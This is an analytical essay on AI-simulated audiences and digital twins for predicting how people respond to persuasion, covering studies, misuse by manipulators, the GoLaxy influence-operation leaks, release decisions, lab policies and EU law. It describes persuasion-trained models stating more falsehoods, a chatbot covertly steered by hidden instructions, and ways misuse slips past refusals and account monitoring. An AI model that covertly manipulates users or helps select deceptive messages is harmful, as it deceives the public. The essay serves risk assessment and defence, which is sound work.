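Training an AI persuader against simulated listeners teaches it the wrong lessons if they change their minds for different reasons than people do. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) examines this with PersuasionTrace, a system in which people report how strongly they believe a claim after every message from an AI persuader. About half of these people hardly changed their beliefs. The others tended to shift early in the conversation and then drift part of the way back.

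Ordinary simulated listeners, which are language models told to play someone with a given starting belief, seemed less human than real people to a judge model. It scored transcripts and belief changes from 0 to 100, and real people averaged 80.0 and the simulated listeners 64.7.

Another test used a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. It moved ordinary simulated listeners about 8 points further on a 100-point scale than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved the listener by 89 points, after GPT-5 had moved the same listener by less than one. When the researchers ranked six persuaders by success with these listeners, the repetitive one came second, ahead of four leading language models.

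Moore and colleagues also built a listener that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs, including related ones, and updates them by a fixed rule. It scored 81.3 for human-likeness. The repetitive persuader came last with this listener, so the choice of simulator can determine which persuader appears to be best. However, the new listener isn't clearly better at predicting individuals. When the researchers compared simulated beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar positions, its average error was 14.3 points, compared with 14.5 for the ordinary listener. The human participants talked only to GPT-5, so the study doesn't show how far repetition would have moved them.

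A team can use this test with almost no extra work by adding to its list a message that only restates the conclusion. If the simulated audience ranks that message near the top, there is little reason to trust the rest of the ranking.

Direct comparisons with people are still small. In *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), five people had 50 conversations with an AI persuader, which then had the same conversations with simulated versions of them. The average persuasion scores were similar, at 4.94 for people and 4.77 for the simulations on a nine-point scale. Across conversations, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.45. A judge model assigned the scores from the transcripts, so the comparison doesn't show whether the simulations changed their minds when the people did.

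### Learning from real people instead

Training on human reactions avoids the quirks of simulated listeners, but it doesn't guarantee a more persuasive model. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested how several stages of training affected persuasion. They asked 835 Americans for their opinions on ten political questions before and after reading a text on each. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the same model before that stage. Further preference tuning, based on which arguments had changed people's attitudes more, added only 0.03, which was not significant.

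The effect of training also depended on participants' prior views, so the averages don't apply equally to everyone. GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text, even though Bai and colleagues had found effects of two to four points with older models. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single comparison in this experiment.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg's group, used much more data, from 76,977 participants and covering 707 political issues. The researchers trained some models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive dialogues from an earlier round. They also used 56,283 further conversations to train a model that predicts how much each turn will change a person's belief, and used its predictions to choose replies. This predictor is a kind of simulated audience, but it was fitted to real people's reactions, much like the headline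 model that Jung and An trained on clicks. Training for persuasion made the models substantially more persuasive.

Where the methods made models more persuasive, they also made the models' factual claims wrong more often. Because a similar trade-off appears with human listeners, the gullibility of simulated jurors can't fully explain the falsehoods in Wei and colleagues' courtroom. The trade-off doesn't mean people found false claims more convincing than true ones. A model that tries to persuade by including as many facts as possible may run out of ones it can state accurately.

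## Judging how much the method helps a manipulator

Suppose a health agency has drafted two messages for smokers in their twenties. One explains that lungs start to recover within months of quitting and gives the number of a free helpline. The other falsely warns that lungs never recover in anyone who still smokes at 25. The audience's digital twins rate both messages 4.1 out of 5 for persuasiveness on average, so staff who look only at the scores have no reason to prefer the honest one.

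The false warning is manipulation even though the agency means well, because it works by deceiving people. More accurate twins wouldn't help separate the two drafts, since an accurate twin of someone who doesn't recognise a lie should rate it highly. Somebody has to check whether the claims are true. Even that isn't always enough, because an advert for a high-interest loan can be entirely accurate and still exploit people if the lender shows it only to compulsive gamblers.

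Simulated audiences sometimes give manipulative messages lower scores. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models playing a politically neutral persona endorsed tweets that used persuasion techniques much less than other tweets. When the same models played a right-leaning persona, the difference almost disappeared. A low score may reflect the political label in the prompt, so an agency can't rely on it to catch manipulation.

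The method is available to honest and dishonest senders alike. The argument that it will add greatly to the harm manipulators do rests on four claims:

1. Models can predict how people will react to harmful messages.
2. Someone who has those predictions will choose more effective messages.
3. The improvement goes beyond what manipulators can already get in other ways, such as testing adverts on live audiences.
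4. The quality of manipulators' messages is what limits the harm now, and not how many people see the messages or trust the sender.

The evidence gets weaker further down the list.

### Predicting reactions to harmful messages

In their *Nature* paper, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested the potential for misuse by examining whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley concludes that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccine messages and still help someone find the most effective ones in an existing set.

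Refusals are a poor defence here because the request looks harmless. Writing a false post is plainly harmful, but predicting how people will react to one produces only a number, which a public health researcher might also ask for. In the *Nature* paper, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also predicted experimental results well. Someone using one of these models doesn't need a company's permission.

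Moderators could use the same predictions defensively. A platform has far more posts about vaccines than its staff can read, and a model could put those likely to do the most harm at the top of the queue. The platform can also combine a post's predicted effect with the number of people who have already seen it, whereas a manipulator has to choose a post before knowing how far it will spread.

A high predicted effect justifies reviewing a post but not removing it. An accurate news report about a rare side effect might lower vaccination intentions more than a crude falsehood would. A platform that deleted whatever its model expected to be persuasive would suppress true information, because the model predicts a post's effect and not its accuracy. The agency's scores couldn't show that its warning was false for the same reason.

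The vaccine test concerned which posts have larger effects. Predicting *who* will believe a false claim seems harder. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) gave models data on survey participants' demographics, attitudes, behaviour and personal networks, then compared the models' answers with the participants' own on whether they believed false claims and would share them. The models gave too much weight to attitudes and too little to social networks. A manipulator relying on such a simulation would target people whose opinions fit the
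 claim and miss those who believe it because their friends do.

Realistic answers don't show that a simulation can predict effects either. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) question the common practice of trusting a simulation's estimates of effects because its answers resemble real ones. For a risk assessment, a demonstration in which simulated voters talk convincingly about a piece of propaganda is no evidence that the propaganda would work, or that the simulation could predict whether it would.

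This evidence is enough to accept the first claim for average effects, at least for short texts like those in survey experiments. There is much less evidence that the claim holds for individuals.

### Choosing and tailoring messages

Moderately accurate predictions still improve the choice of message, but not by much. For the election adverts discussed earlier, choosing among 100 drafts gained about one percentage point at best. Those adverts came from campaigns with reputations to protect, whereas a manipulator willing to lie can choose from a wider range of drafts. If the effects of those drafts vary more, choosing well gains more. Training a model on simulated reactions might increase the gain further, though the most striking results so far were measured on simulated listeners.

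The greater fear is that a manipulator could find the words most likely to persuade each person. Studies disagree about how much this kind of tailoring helps. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarizes evidence that messages tailored to people's personalities or values can do better than generic ones, and that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. However, other large studies found that *microtargeting*, or choosing a message for each person based on their characteristics, added little to a strong generic prompt.

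The debate result suggests that tailoring helped, since GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than the human debaters when it lacked that information. But *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that AI-written appeals for donations outperformed human ones at every level of personalisation, so their advantage didn't depend on knowing the reader.

How much the method helps also depends on the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites experiments by Tappin and colleagues on two policies. Messages shifted opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whether the researchers picked them at random or optimised them. On an immigration policy, messages clearly shifted opinion only when they were microtargeted.

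A message can also be tailored to the conversation instead of the reader. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) found that replies challenging abusive posts had an advantage when they took account of the context. A writer can get that advantage by reading the thread, without building a digital twin.

*How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) helps to explain why the results vary so much. In three studies in China with 618 participants in total, GPT-4 wrote pairs of messages, one for people high in a personality trait and one for people low in it. For example, one smartwatch advert was for people open to new experiences and the other was for down-to-earth people. Participants read both messages and marked on an 11-point scale which was more persuasive, which made them feel more positive about the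 product and which made them more likely to act. They then took a personality test.

In the first study, personality made a reliable difference for only one of four pairs. Conscientious people leaned more than others towards the flu-vaccine message written for them. Xu and colleagues noticed that tailoring had changed the messages' content as well as their style. For example, the smartwatch advert for open people described "a timepiece of art" and included little about what the watch could do.

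The second study therefore used pairs in which both messages mentioned the same main features. In nearly all comparisons, people now tended to prefer the message written for their own personality, and the preferences of those high and low in the trait differed by 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations. The third study covered five other subjects, including a music festival and disaster relief, and found the same pattern in 16 of 18 comparisons.

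The same data contain a good argument against tailoring, although these results seem to favour it. In the second study, participants overall preferred the vaccine message written for conscientious people by about 0.48 standard deviations from neutral. The more and less conscientious halves differed by at most 0.45, so each half was within about 0.23 of the overall average. Even the less conscientious half must therefore have preferred that message on average, by at least about a quarter of a standard deviation, so matching messages to personality would have given them the version they liked less.

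The music festival shows this even more clearly. Participants preferred the advert written for extraverts by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations, and no matching effect in that study exceeded 0.68. Introverts, too, must have preferred that advert on average. Xu and colleagues attribute these preferences to shared ideas about the subject, for example that festivals are sociable and that vaccination is responsible. A manipulator can exploit those ideas without knowing anything about the individual reader.

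The studies probably also overstate how well tailoring works. Participants saw the two versions side by side, which makes differences in style easy to notice, whereas someone scrolling through a feed sees only one. They said which message persuaded them more, but the researchers didn't measure any change in attitude against a comparison group. Xu and colleagues knew each person's traits from a 44-item questionnaire, but a manipulator would usually have to guess them. Nearly all the participants were young graduates, who may not respond like the rest of the population.

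Digital twins might reveal something more useful than personality, such as a particular worry that makes one person receptive. But to use it, a manipulator needs to predict how the same message affects different people, and GPT-4 was weak at this. Until those predictions improve, it will be hard to do better than sending everyone the message that works best on average.

### What manipulators can already do

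Anyone who can buy adverts can show several versions to real people and keep the one that gets the most clicks. This measures behaviour, which a digital twin can only predict. Twins would let a well-funded operation that already tests this way screen its drafts faster, but would probably help it little otherwise.

Other manipulators can't test messages live, because they lack money or because platforms keep removing their accounts. They have to rely on their own judgement, and even political professionals are poor at judging which messages will persuade people. Predictions as good as people's pooled forecasts would be a real improvement for these manipulators. So the method probably helps a small group with little money more than a large one that already tests live, but helping the small group would add less to the total harm because it reaches fewer people.

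Simulated tests are also private, which may be the most important new thing about them. When a manipulator tests drafts on live audiences, some people will complain or take screenshots, and the platform keeps records. A simulated test shows the drafts to no real people and leaves no trace on a platform, so researchers who study influence operations have less to find, and the first version anyone sees may be the one that scored best. A manipulator could also test material too incriminating to show to a survey panel.

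Testing messages privately on digital twins also helps legitimate researchers, who can estimate how dangerous a piece of propaganda is without showing it to volunteers, some of whom might believe it.

But a test that involves no people can't show whether its results are wrong. One openly published example is *LLM services in the management of social communications* (Dyachenko, Humenna and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used GPT-4 to adapt messages to recipients' historical, cultural and political background, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge how virtual people would respond to the original and adapted versions. The adapted messages lowered the virtual people's median attitude by 2.5 points and raised their median intention to act by 0.2.

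The experiment can't show whether adapting the messages would really annoy people or whether Claude misjudged their reactions. A manipulator who tested messages entirely in private would face the same uncertainty, and would have to show at least some messages to real people to remove it. Published experiments on similar subjects could reduce the uncertainty, but a model that predicts reactions to old messages well may still fail on a new one.

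### Reach and trust

Better wording can do little if few people see a message or if those who see it distrust the sender. To test how much this matters, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot with the usual features of popular ones, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

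One group used only the ordinary chatbot. The second group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a referendum. The covert chatbot would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

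The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to discuss universal basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to it had had any conversation that mentioned the subject. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but by the end 40% had still never encountered the subject. Conditions were favourable, since the researchers had chosen a policy that relates to jobs, money and AI, and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

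Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. If the chatbot had no effect on the 40% it never reached, its average effect on the others was about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.60), which is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark, made at most once in a session, persuades less than a discussion of the subject.

A slanted answer can shift attitudes more when people are already talking about the topic. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version instructed to present social media favourably moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced one, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A company that wanted to influence its users would therefore do better to slant answers to questions they often ask than to introduce a subject of its own.

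Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into a long political discussion. That seems right for chatbots, but it applies less well to adverts and posts, which people see without asking to, although they can scroll past them.

Wording also matters more as reach grows, because a message's total effect is the number of readers multiplied by the average effect on each. Suppose a false post lowers the share of its readers who intend to get vaccinated by one percentage point. If 10,000 people read it, 100 fewer will intend to get vaccinated. A version that is 50% more effective would dissuade another 50. With ten million readers, the same improvement would dissuade another 50,000. The method could therefore do the most damage if used by those who already have a large audience, such as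 governments, big campaigns and the platforms themselves, even if it improves their messages less because they have other ways to test them.

*Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024) uses an epidemic model of US counties that separates reach (how much anti-vaccine content people see on Twitter) from persuasion (the rate at which people exposed to it become hesitant). The model fitted real data on exposure, vaccinations and cases better than simpler models that ignored hesitancy, though a good fit is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. In this model, a manipulator who used twins to improve a message's wording could raise the rate at which readers become hesitant, even if the number of readers stayed the same.

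Someone might instead use twins to find posts that people will share, which would also increase reach. Current results give little reason to expect this to work. The models tested by Bojić and colleagues predicted people's reactions to posts, including shares, less accurately than a rule that always predicts no reaction. Sharing also depends on who knows whom, and the simulated respondents in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* gave too little weight to those connections.

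Trust is difficult to simulate because a twin usually sees a message without its sender, while a real reader may know who sent it. Karinshak's participants, for example, stopped preferring GPT-3's vaccination messages once they knew the source. A manipulator's well-worded message may therefore persuade a reader less than a dull one from the reader's doctor.

### Synthetic voters in campaigns

Political consultants have an obvious use for simulated audiences, but predictions of that use are easier to find than records of it. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), a podcast about the US midterm elections, Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University says she wouldn't be surprised if a couple of key Senate campaigns experimented with synthetic voters. She expects the technology to be at the cutting edge of the 2028 presidential race. Neither remark is evidence that any campaign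 used synthetic voters in 2026 or won votes with them.

Karpas also interviews Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team proposed conditions for such use in a 2025 paper. *Fake Plastic Voters* argues that a party should not use a simulated focus group to learn how people make sense of politics, because the simulation would miss the silences, embarrassment and shared interpretation that make real groups informative. The party may use one to help make decisions, such as which message to adopt, depending on the stakes and how closely the simulation resembles real voters.

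A political party can use simulated voters in an internal brainstorm with little risk because it can discard the result, but a decision about joining an alliance is too important to base on them. Novelli regards simply asking a chatbot to invent a voter as the least reliable option, since models tend to produce average people and miss the unusual ones who influence others. Digital twins resemble real voters most closely, but they raise the most legal difficulties and need the most computing. Novelli prefers synthetic populations that reproduce the distribution of voters' characteristics without copying any real individual.

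These conditions are a sensible way to protect a party from its own mistakes, but they do less to protect voters. A party takes little risk with a misleading leaflet that it tests in private and can withdraw at any time, but a voter who believes the leaflet has still been deceived. Anyone adopting the conditions would also need to judge separately whether the message is honest.

Stromer-Galley worries about a harm that could occur even if everyone is honest. Politicians shape what the public talks about, so if they take their idea of public opinion from simulations and repeat it back, the public may start to adjust to an invented version of itself. She concedes that human focus groups were never very representative either, since they over-sampled white and middle-class people. Her concern is plausible, but the podcast offers no evidence that this has happened.

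### The GoLaxy documents

The best-documented case of an influence operation with ambitions of this kind is GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2025, *The New York Times* reported on a leak of 399 pages of its internal papers. Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents* makes them available in an archive at Vanderbilt University. The documents contain evidence of what the company built and promised, which is easy to confuse with evidence of what worked.

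The evidence is clearest about data collection. Defense One (2025) reports that GoLaxy had profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other people. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), Doublethink Lab, a research organisation in Taipei, found a system for watching Taiwanese politicians and following public sentiment during elections. GoLaxy disputes part of this. In a statement quoted by Militarnyi's *Researchers Uncover Chinese Company Using AI for Propaganda*, it said its products relied mainly on open-source data, "without any specialized data collection targeting U.S. officials".

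Lawfare summarises the documents as describing a "Smart Propaganda System" that gathers millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates "resilient personas". These personas are fake online identities that deliver messages, whereas the personas in a simulated audience receive messages so that someone can predict how people will react. A system that can profile people and write messages for them can't necessarily simulate their reactions.

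GoLaxy went further in private, claiming that it could reshape public opinion on behalf of the Chinese government and precisely target individual internet users, according to the *Times* report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The Record describes this as a move from mass-produced slogans to messages aimed at individuals' weak spots, which would clearly be manipulation. But the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) places GoLaxy among the for-profit firms that help the Communist Party influence opinion abroad, and a company seeking contracts has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

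Accounts differ on how much GoLaxy has used the system. In an essay republished by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson write that, based on the documents, the company is already running such operations. Defense One reports that, according to the researchers, the company launched campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, and adds that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control of it. Firstpost says that no direct campaigns had yet been observed, apparently referring to the United States.

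Even if every account of these campaigns is correct, the accounts don't show that the campaigns changed anyone's mind. Showing that would require comparing people who saw the material with similar people who did not. The experiments on personality and microtargeting give little reason to assume an unprecedented amount of persuasion, even if the ability to tailor messages to the individual is unprecedented, as Goldstein says in Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025).

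In the same article, Benson says that people used to think cost, scale and human labour limited the reach of foreign propaganda, and that GoLaxy shows they no longer do. If Benson is right, the main danger comes from AI that writes and distributes messages cheaply, and a manipulator can use that without simulating an audience. GoLaxy's profiles could in principle be used to build digital twins. But the company says it works mainly from open sources, and people's Facebook posts did little to improve the twins that Di Cursi and colleagues tested.

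## Safeguards for researchers, developers and regulators

Researchers' decisions about what to publish matter because a manipulator can reuse their data, code and trained models. A consent form, however, wouldn't stop a company like GoLaxy from profiling people. Model developers and regulators have more direct power over manipulators, but they can use it only if they find out what someone is doing, and tests on digital twins are easy to hide.

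### Consent and ethics review

Unlike someone who agrees to rate ten messages, a person who agrees to have a digital twin doesn't know even roughly what she is giving away, because whoever holds the twin can ask it questions she would have refused to answer. Maya, the invented smoker, might be glad for her twin to rate antismoking messages but not for a tobacco company to test adverts on it. A useful consent form would tell her what kinds of question the twin will answer, who may run it, whether her data will go to the company that hosts the model, and when the team will delete it.

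The consent form should also tell participants accurately whether they can withdraw their data later. If a participant's twin is only a prompt, the team can remove it by deleting the participant's profile and ratings. If the team has fine-tuned a model on the participant's answers, it would have to retrain the model without them, which it may not be able to afford. It could instead set a deadline for withdrawal.

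Many people answered surveys before anyone was building digital twins. Han and colleagues reused participants' ratings of antismoking messages to predict other ratings of such messages, which seems close enough to what the participants were helping with, but predicting the same people's votes would need new consent.

Consent protects only the people whose data go into the twins. Even if 301 smokers consent to every use of their data, someone can use their twins to mislead millions of other smokers who never consented.

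Ethics review has a similar gap. The Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with human subjects, covers researchers who use or generate identifiable private information about a living person, even if they never contact that person. Building a twin from a named smoker's interview therefore needs review or a formal exemption, but building one from anonymised answers usually doesn't. Wei and colleagues trained a persuader on simulated jurors, which involved no human listeners, but the resulting model could mislead people later. When a board reviews a study, the Common Rule says it should not count the long-range effects of applying the findings among the risks.

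A team that wants advice on misuse has to arrange it separately. For instance, it could ask a colleague outside the project to consider who might want the tool and what those people could already do without it. It isn't clear how well such reviews predict misuse, but they take little effort and are most useful before the team collects data it may regret holding.

### Deciding what to release

Suppose a university team has built digital twins of 300 smokers and run a randomised trial of antismoking messages. It has fine-tuned an open model on the trial's results to predict how much a message will change a given smoker's intention to quit. The team now has to decide what to publish.

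| Item | Benefit of release | Main risk | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | Other teams learn how accurate the twins were and where they failed. | A manipulator learns which approach is worth copying. | Publish the results, but describe any harmful test messages without printing them. |
| Code | Others can check the results and test their own twins. | A manipulator saves some programming time. | Release the code with invented profiles to run it on. |
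| Personal data | Others can build and compare twins without recruiting anyone. | Someone recognises a participant, or questions her twin about private matters. | Let approved researchers analyse the data on a secure server. |
| Trained predictor | Health agencies can screen drafts cheaply. | Anyone can screen drafts, including false ones. | Host the model, restrict it to messages about smoking and keep a record of its use. |

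The easiest decision is to publish the findings. Researchers have already shown publicly that models can, in general, predict the effects of messages, so keeping new findings secret would mostly hurt health agencies that need to know when the predictions fail. Withholding the code would also achieve little, because building a digital twin takes little programming.

The personal data puts people who trusted the team at risk. Removing names isn't enough, because a few facts about someone's age, household, job and smoking may identify them to people who know them, and a two-hour life story almost certainly would. Park and colleagues, who faced this problem with their interviews, proposed in 2024 to give everyone access to combined answers on fixed tasks and to require researchers to apply for individual answers to new questions.

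The trained predictor deserves the most thought because, like Jung and An's small headline model, it may predict people's responses better than a public chatbot can. The team can't recall the model once people have downloaded it, and people may be able to recover some of its training data. It could also be misused without any false messages. For example, a tobacco company could use the lowest-ranked messages to find wording that weakens people's intention to quit.

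The risk of releasing a model depends on what it has learned. A predictor of how helpful smokers find tips about drinking water is nearly useless for anything else, so the team could release it without much worry. One trained on what lowers people's intention to get vaccinated should stay on the team's own server. The smoking predictor falls between these two, and a good compromise would be to release a version that predicts only a message's average effect. Most agencies need nothing more, and nobody could use it to pick out receptive individuals.

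### Requests that look harmless

A request to predict how a particular smoker would rate a message looks the same whether it comes from a health agency or from someone trying to find the most persuasive lie.

A careful policy can forbid manipulation and still allow text analysis. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ruled out any use of them for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. It also instructed them to help users classify or analyse text they supply, even text the models would refuse to write, reasoning that a user who already has the text gains little from having it transformed.

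That reasoning works for translation or spell-checking, but less well for predicting reactions. Someone may already have 200 false posts about a vaccine but not know which would deter the most people from getting vaccinated. The prediction is the valuable part, and it looks like ordinary classification.

A model can't prevent misuse by asking users what they intend, because a manipulator would lie. OpenAI told its models not to ask, and usually to assume good intentions when the purpose is unclear. For misuse that depends on what people do with an answer, it relied mainly on measures outside the model, such as monitoring accounts for unusual activity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also describes blocking and monitoring as defences against misuse at scale.

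Monitoring many requests together can reveal a pattern of misuse that no single request shows. A large number of requests isn't enough to identify misuse, because honest testing also takes many. For example, asking each of 301 twins about each of 124 messages takes 37,324 requests. Better signs would be drafts that contain known falsehoods, profiles of real politicians, or drafts that become more deceptive after each round of scores. The strongest sign would be the highest-scoring draft later appearing on a network of fake accounts, but a model developer could detect that only with help from social media platforms.

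Even a good monitor would mostly flag innocent customers. Imagine that 1,000 accounts test messages on simulated audiences and ten of them belong to manipulators. If the monitor catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flags about 58 accounts, and only about one in seven of those belongs to a manipulator. A flag should therefore lead to a human review, not an automatic ban. Manipulators can also split their requests among several accounts, or avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

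Stricter refusals would also hinder research. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that refusals generally make simulations worse, especially if researchers have to reword their prompts to get around them. The new wording may change what the study is meant to test. A researcher studying why people believe vaccine rumours needs twins that respond to rumours as the people they represent would, and a model that refuses or lectures can't provide that.

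### What the laboratories have promised

OpenAI once treated persuasion as one of the main dangers of its models, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, OpenAI graded each of these risks from low to critical.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from that list, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now has three other tracked categories. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations into misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a research category, OpenAI's label for dangers it is still learning to measure. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling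 Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue or as a matter for its usage rules.

Investigating accounts is a better way to catch someone using a simulated audience to select lies than testing how well a model argues. But OpenAI could have added these investigations without giving up its commitment to measure persuasion before release. Dropping that commitment makes outsiders less likely to learn if a new model is much more persuasive than the last.

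The position in late 2026 is much the same. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a new Model Spec, published on 29 October and organised around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the old one and found the red lines unchanged, so the ban on scaled manipulation still stands. OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traces the rewrite to two events involving cyberattacks, which gives little reason to expect persuasion to return to the framework. The same article reports that OpenAI accepted about 20% more computing to monitor its most capable models, which shows that it will commit resources to a risk it takes seriously.

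According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, customers may not use its products to create or distribute campaign messages at scale. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines these as material for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign that writes its own leaflet and asks how 500 simulated voters would react isn't clearly breaking this rule. OpenAI could close the gap by adding the testing of campaign messages to the definition, but this would also prohibit a lot of honest work. A manipulator would want twins for targeting voters, and Anthropic's policy comes closer to addressing that. Its September 2025 revision relaxed a broad ban on campaign material but kept bans on deception and on targeting voters.

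Written rules also don't guarantee that a model follows them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against developers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average against OpenAI's own rules, but lower on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. The test is worth repeating on current models, since GPT-4.1 is now old and the study's main scores come from models judging their own answers, so the figure doesn't show how current models behave.

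Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI by adding harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), keeps it. A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to make severe harm more likely. The company would then need to argue in a written safety case that its safeguards, such as monitoring and checks on users' identity, make release acceptable. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change a lot.

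Google DeepMind (2026) tests models in experiments with people. It measures participants' attitudes, then randomly assigns them to a model told to steer them, a model not told to do so, or a comparison without AI. Afterwards it measures their attitudes again, along with their behaviour. These experiments provide much better evidence than tests on simulated listeners.

However, the threshold applies to changes that occur "over the course of interactions with the model". Someone who reads a leaflet that a manipulator chose using digital twins never interacts with a model. A model could be poor at debating and still be good at predicting which of 200 lies will work. Google DeepMind could measure this predictive ability without exposing anyone to harmful messages, by having its models rank ones whose effects researchers have already measured, much as Ashokkumar and colleagues did with vaccine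 posts.

The framework also relies on the company's own judgement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the April update overall but criticises its limited accountability to outsiders. Among other factors, Google DeepMind may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning makes sense for a single company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

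### What European law covers

Three EU laws can apply to someone who uses digital twins to manipulate people. Only data-protection law clearly covers testing messages privately on the twins. The other two mostly apply once a message reaches the public.

The AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both have applied since February 2025, and companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

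Testing a message on digital twins does not distort anyone's behaviour, so the test alone almost certainly falls outside these bans. Sending people the message that scored best might fall within them. But if a person wrote a deceptive message and a model only ranked it, a court would have to decide whether the AI system used a deceptive technique or merely helped someone who did. Prosecutors would also have to show that significant harm was likely. That is plausible for a false claim about vaccines, but would be much harder to show for a misleading leaflet about taxes.

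The AI Act separately lists systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, so their developers must manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. The list excludes systems whose output people don't see directly, such as administrative or logistical tools for organising or optimising a campaign. A company selling simulated voters could argue that this exclusion covers its product because real voters never see the scores. That argument might fail, because choosing what to tell voters goes beyond administration and logistics. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

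The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires political adverts to carry labels identifying who paid for them. Advertisers may use personal data to target political adverts online only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. They may not use profiles based on sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions, even with consent.

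The EU's regulation on political advertising would stop a party from using twins to decide which advert each voter sees online, unless the voters had agreed and the profiles contained nothing sensitive. It wouldn't stop the party from testing 100 drafts on twins and showing the best one to everybody, and twins' predictions are most reliable for this use. The regulation counts preparing a message as part of political advertising, so a consultant who is paid to test drafts may have to keep records of the work. Meta and Google responded to the regulation by ending political advertising in the EU, but the rules on targeting adverts do little about networks of fake accounts that post for free.

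The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, applies as soon as someone processes personal data, even if nobody sees the result. It defines *profiling* as automated processing that evaluates a person, for example by predicting their preferences or behaviour. Predicting how Maya would rate a message closely fits this definition. The team needs a legal basis for the prediction, must tell her about it and, if the profiling is extensive, must normally assess the risks in advance. Processing health data or political opinions requires explicit consent or another specific exemption, and European court rulings suggest that this includes inferred opinions, even inaccurate ones. If anyone uses her twin for direct marketing, Maya can object and they must stop.

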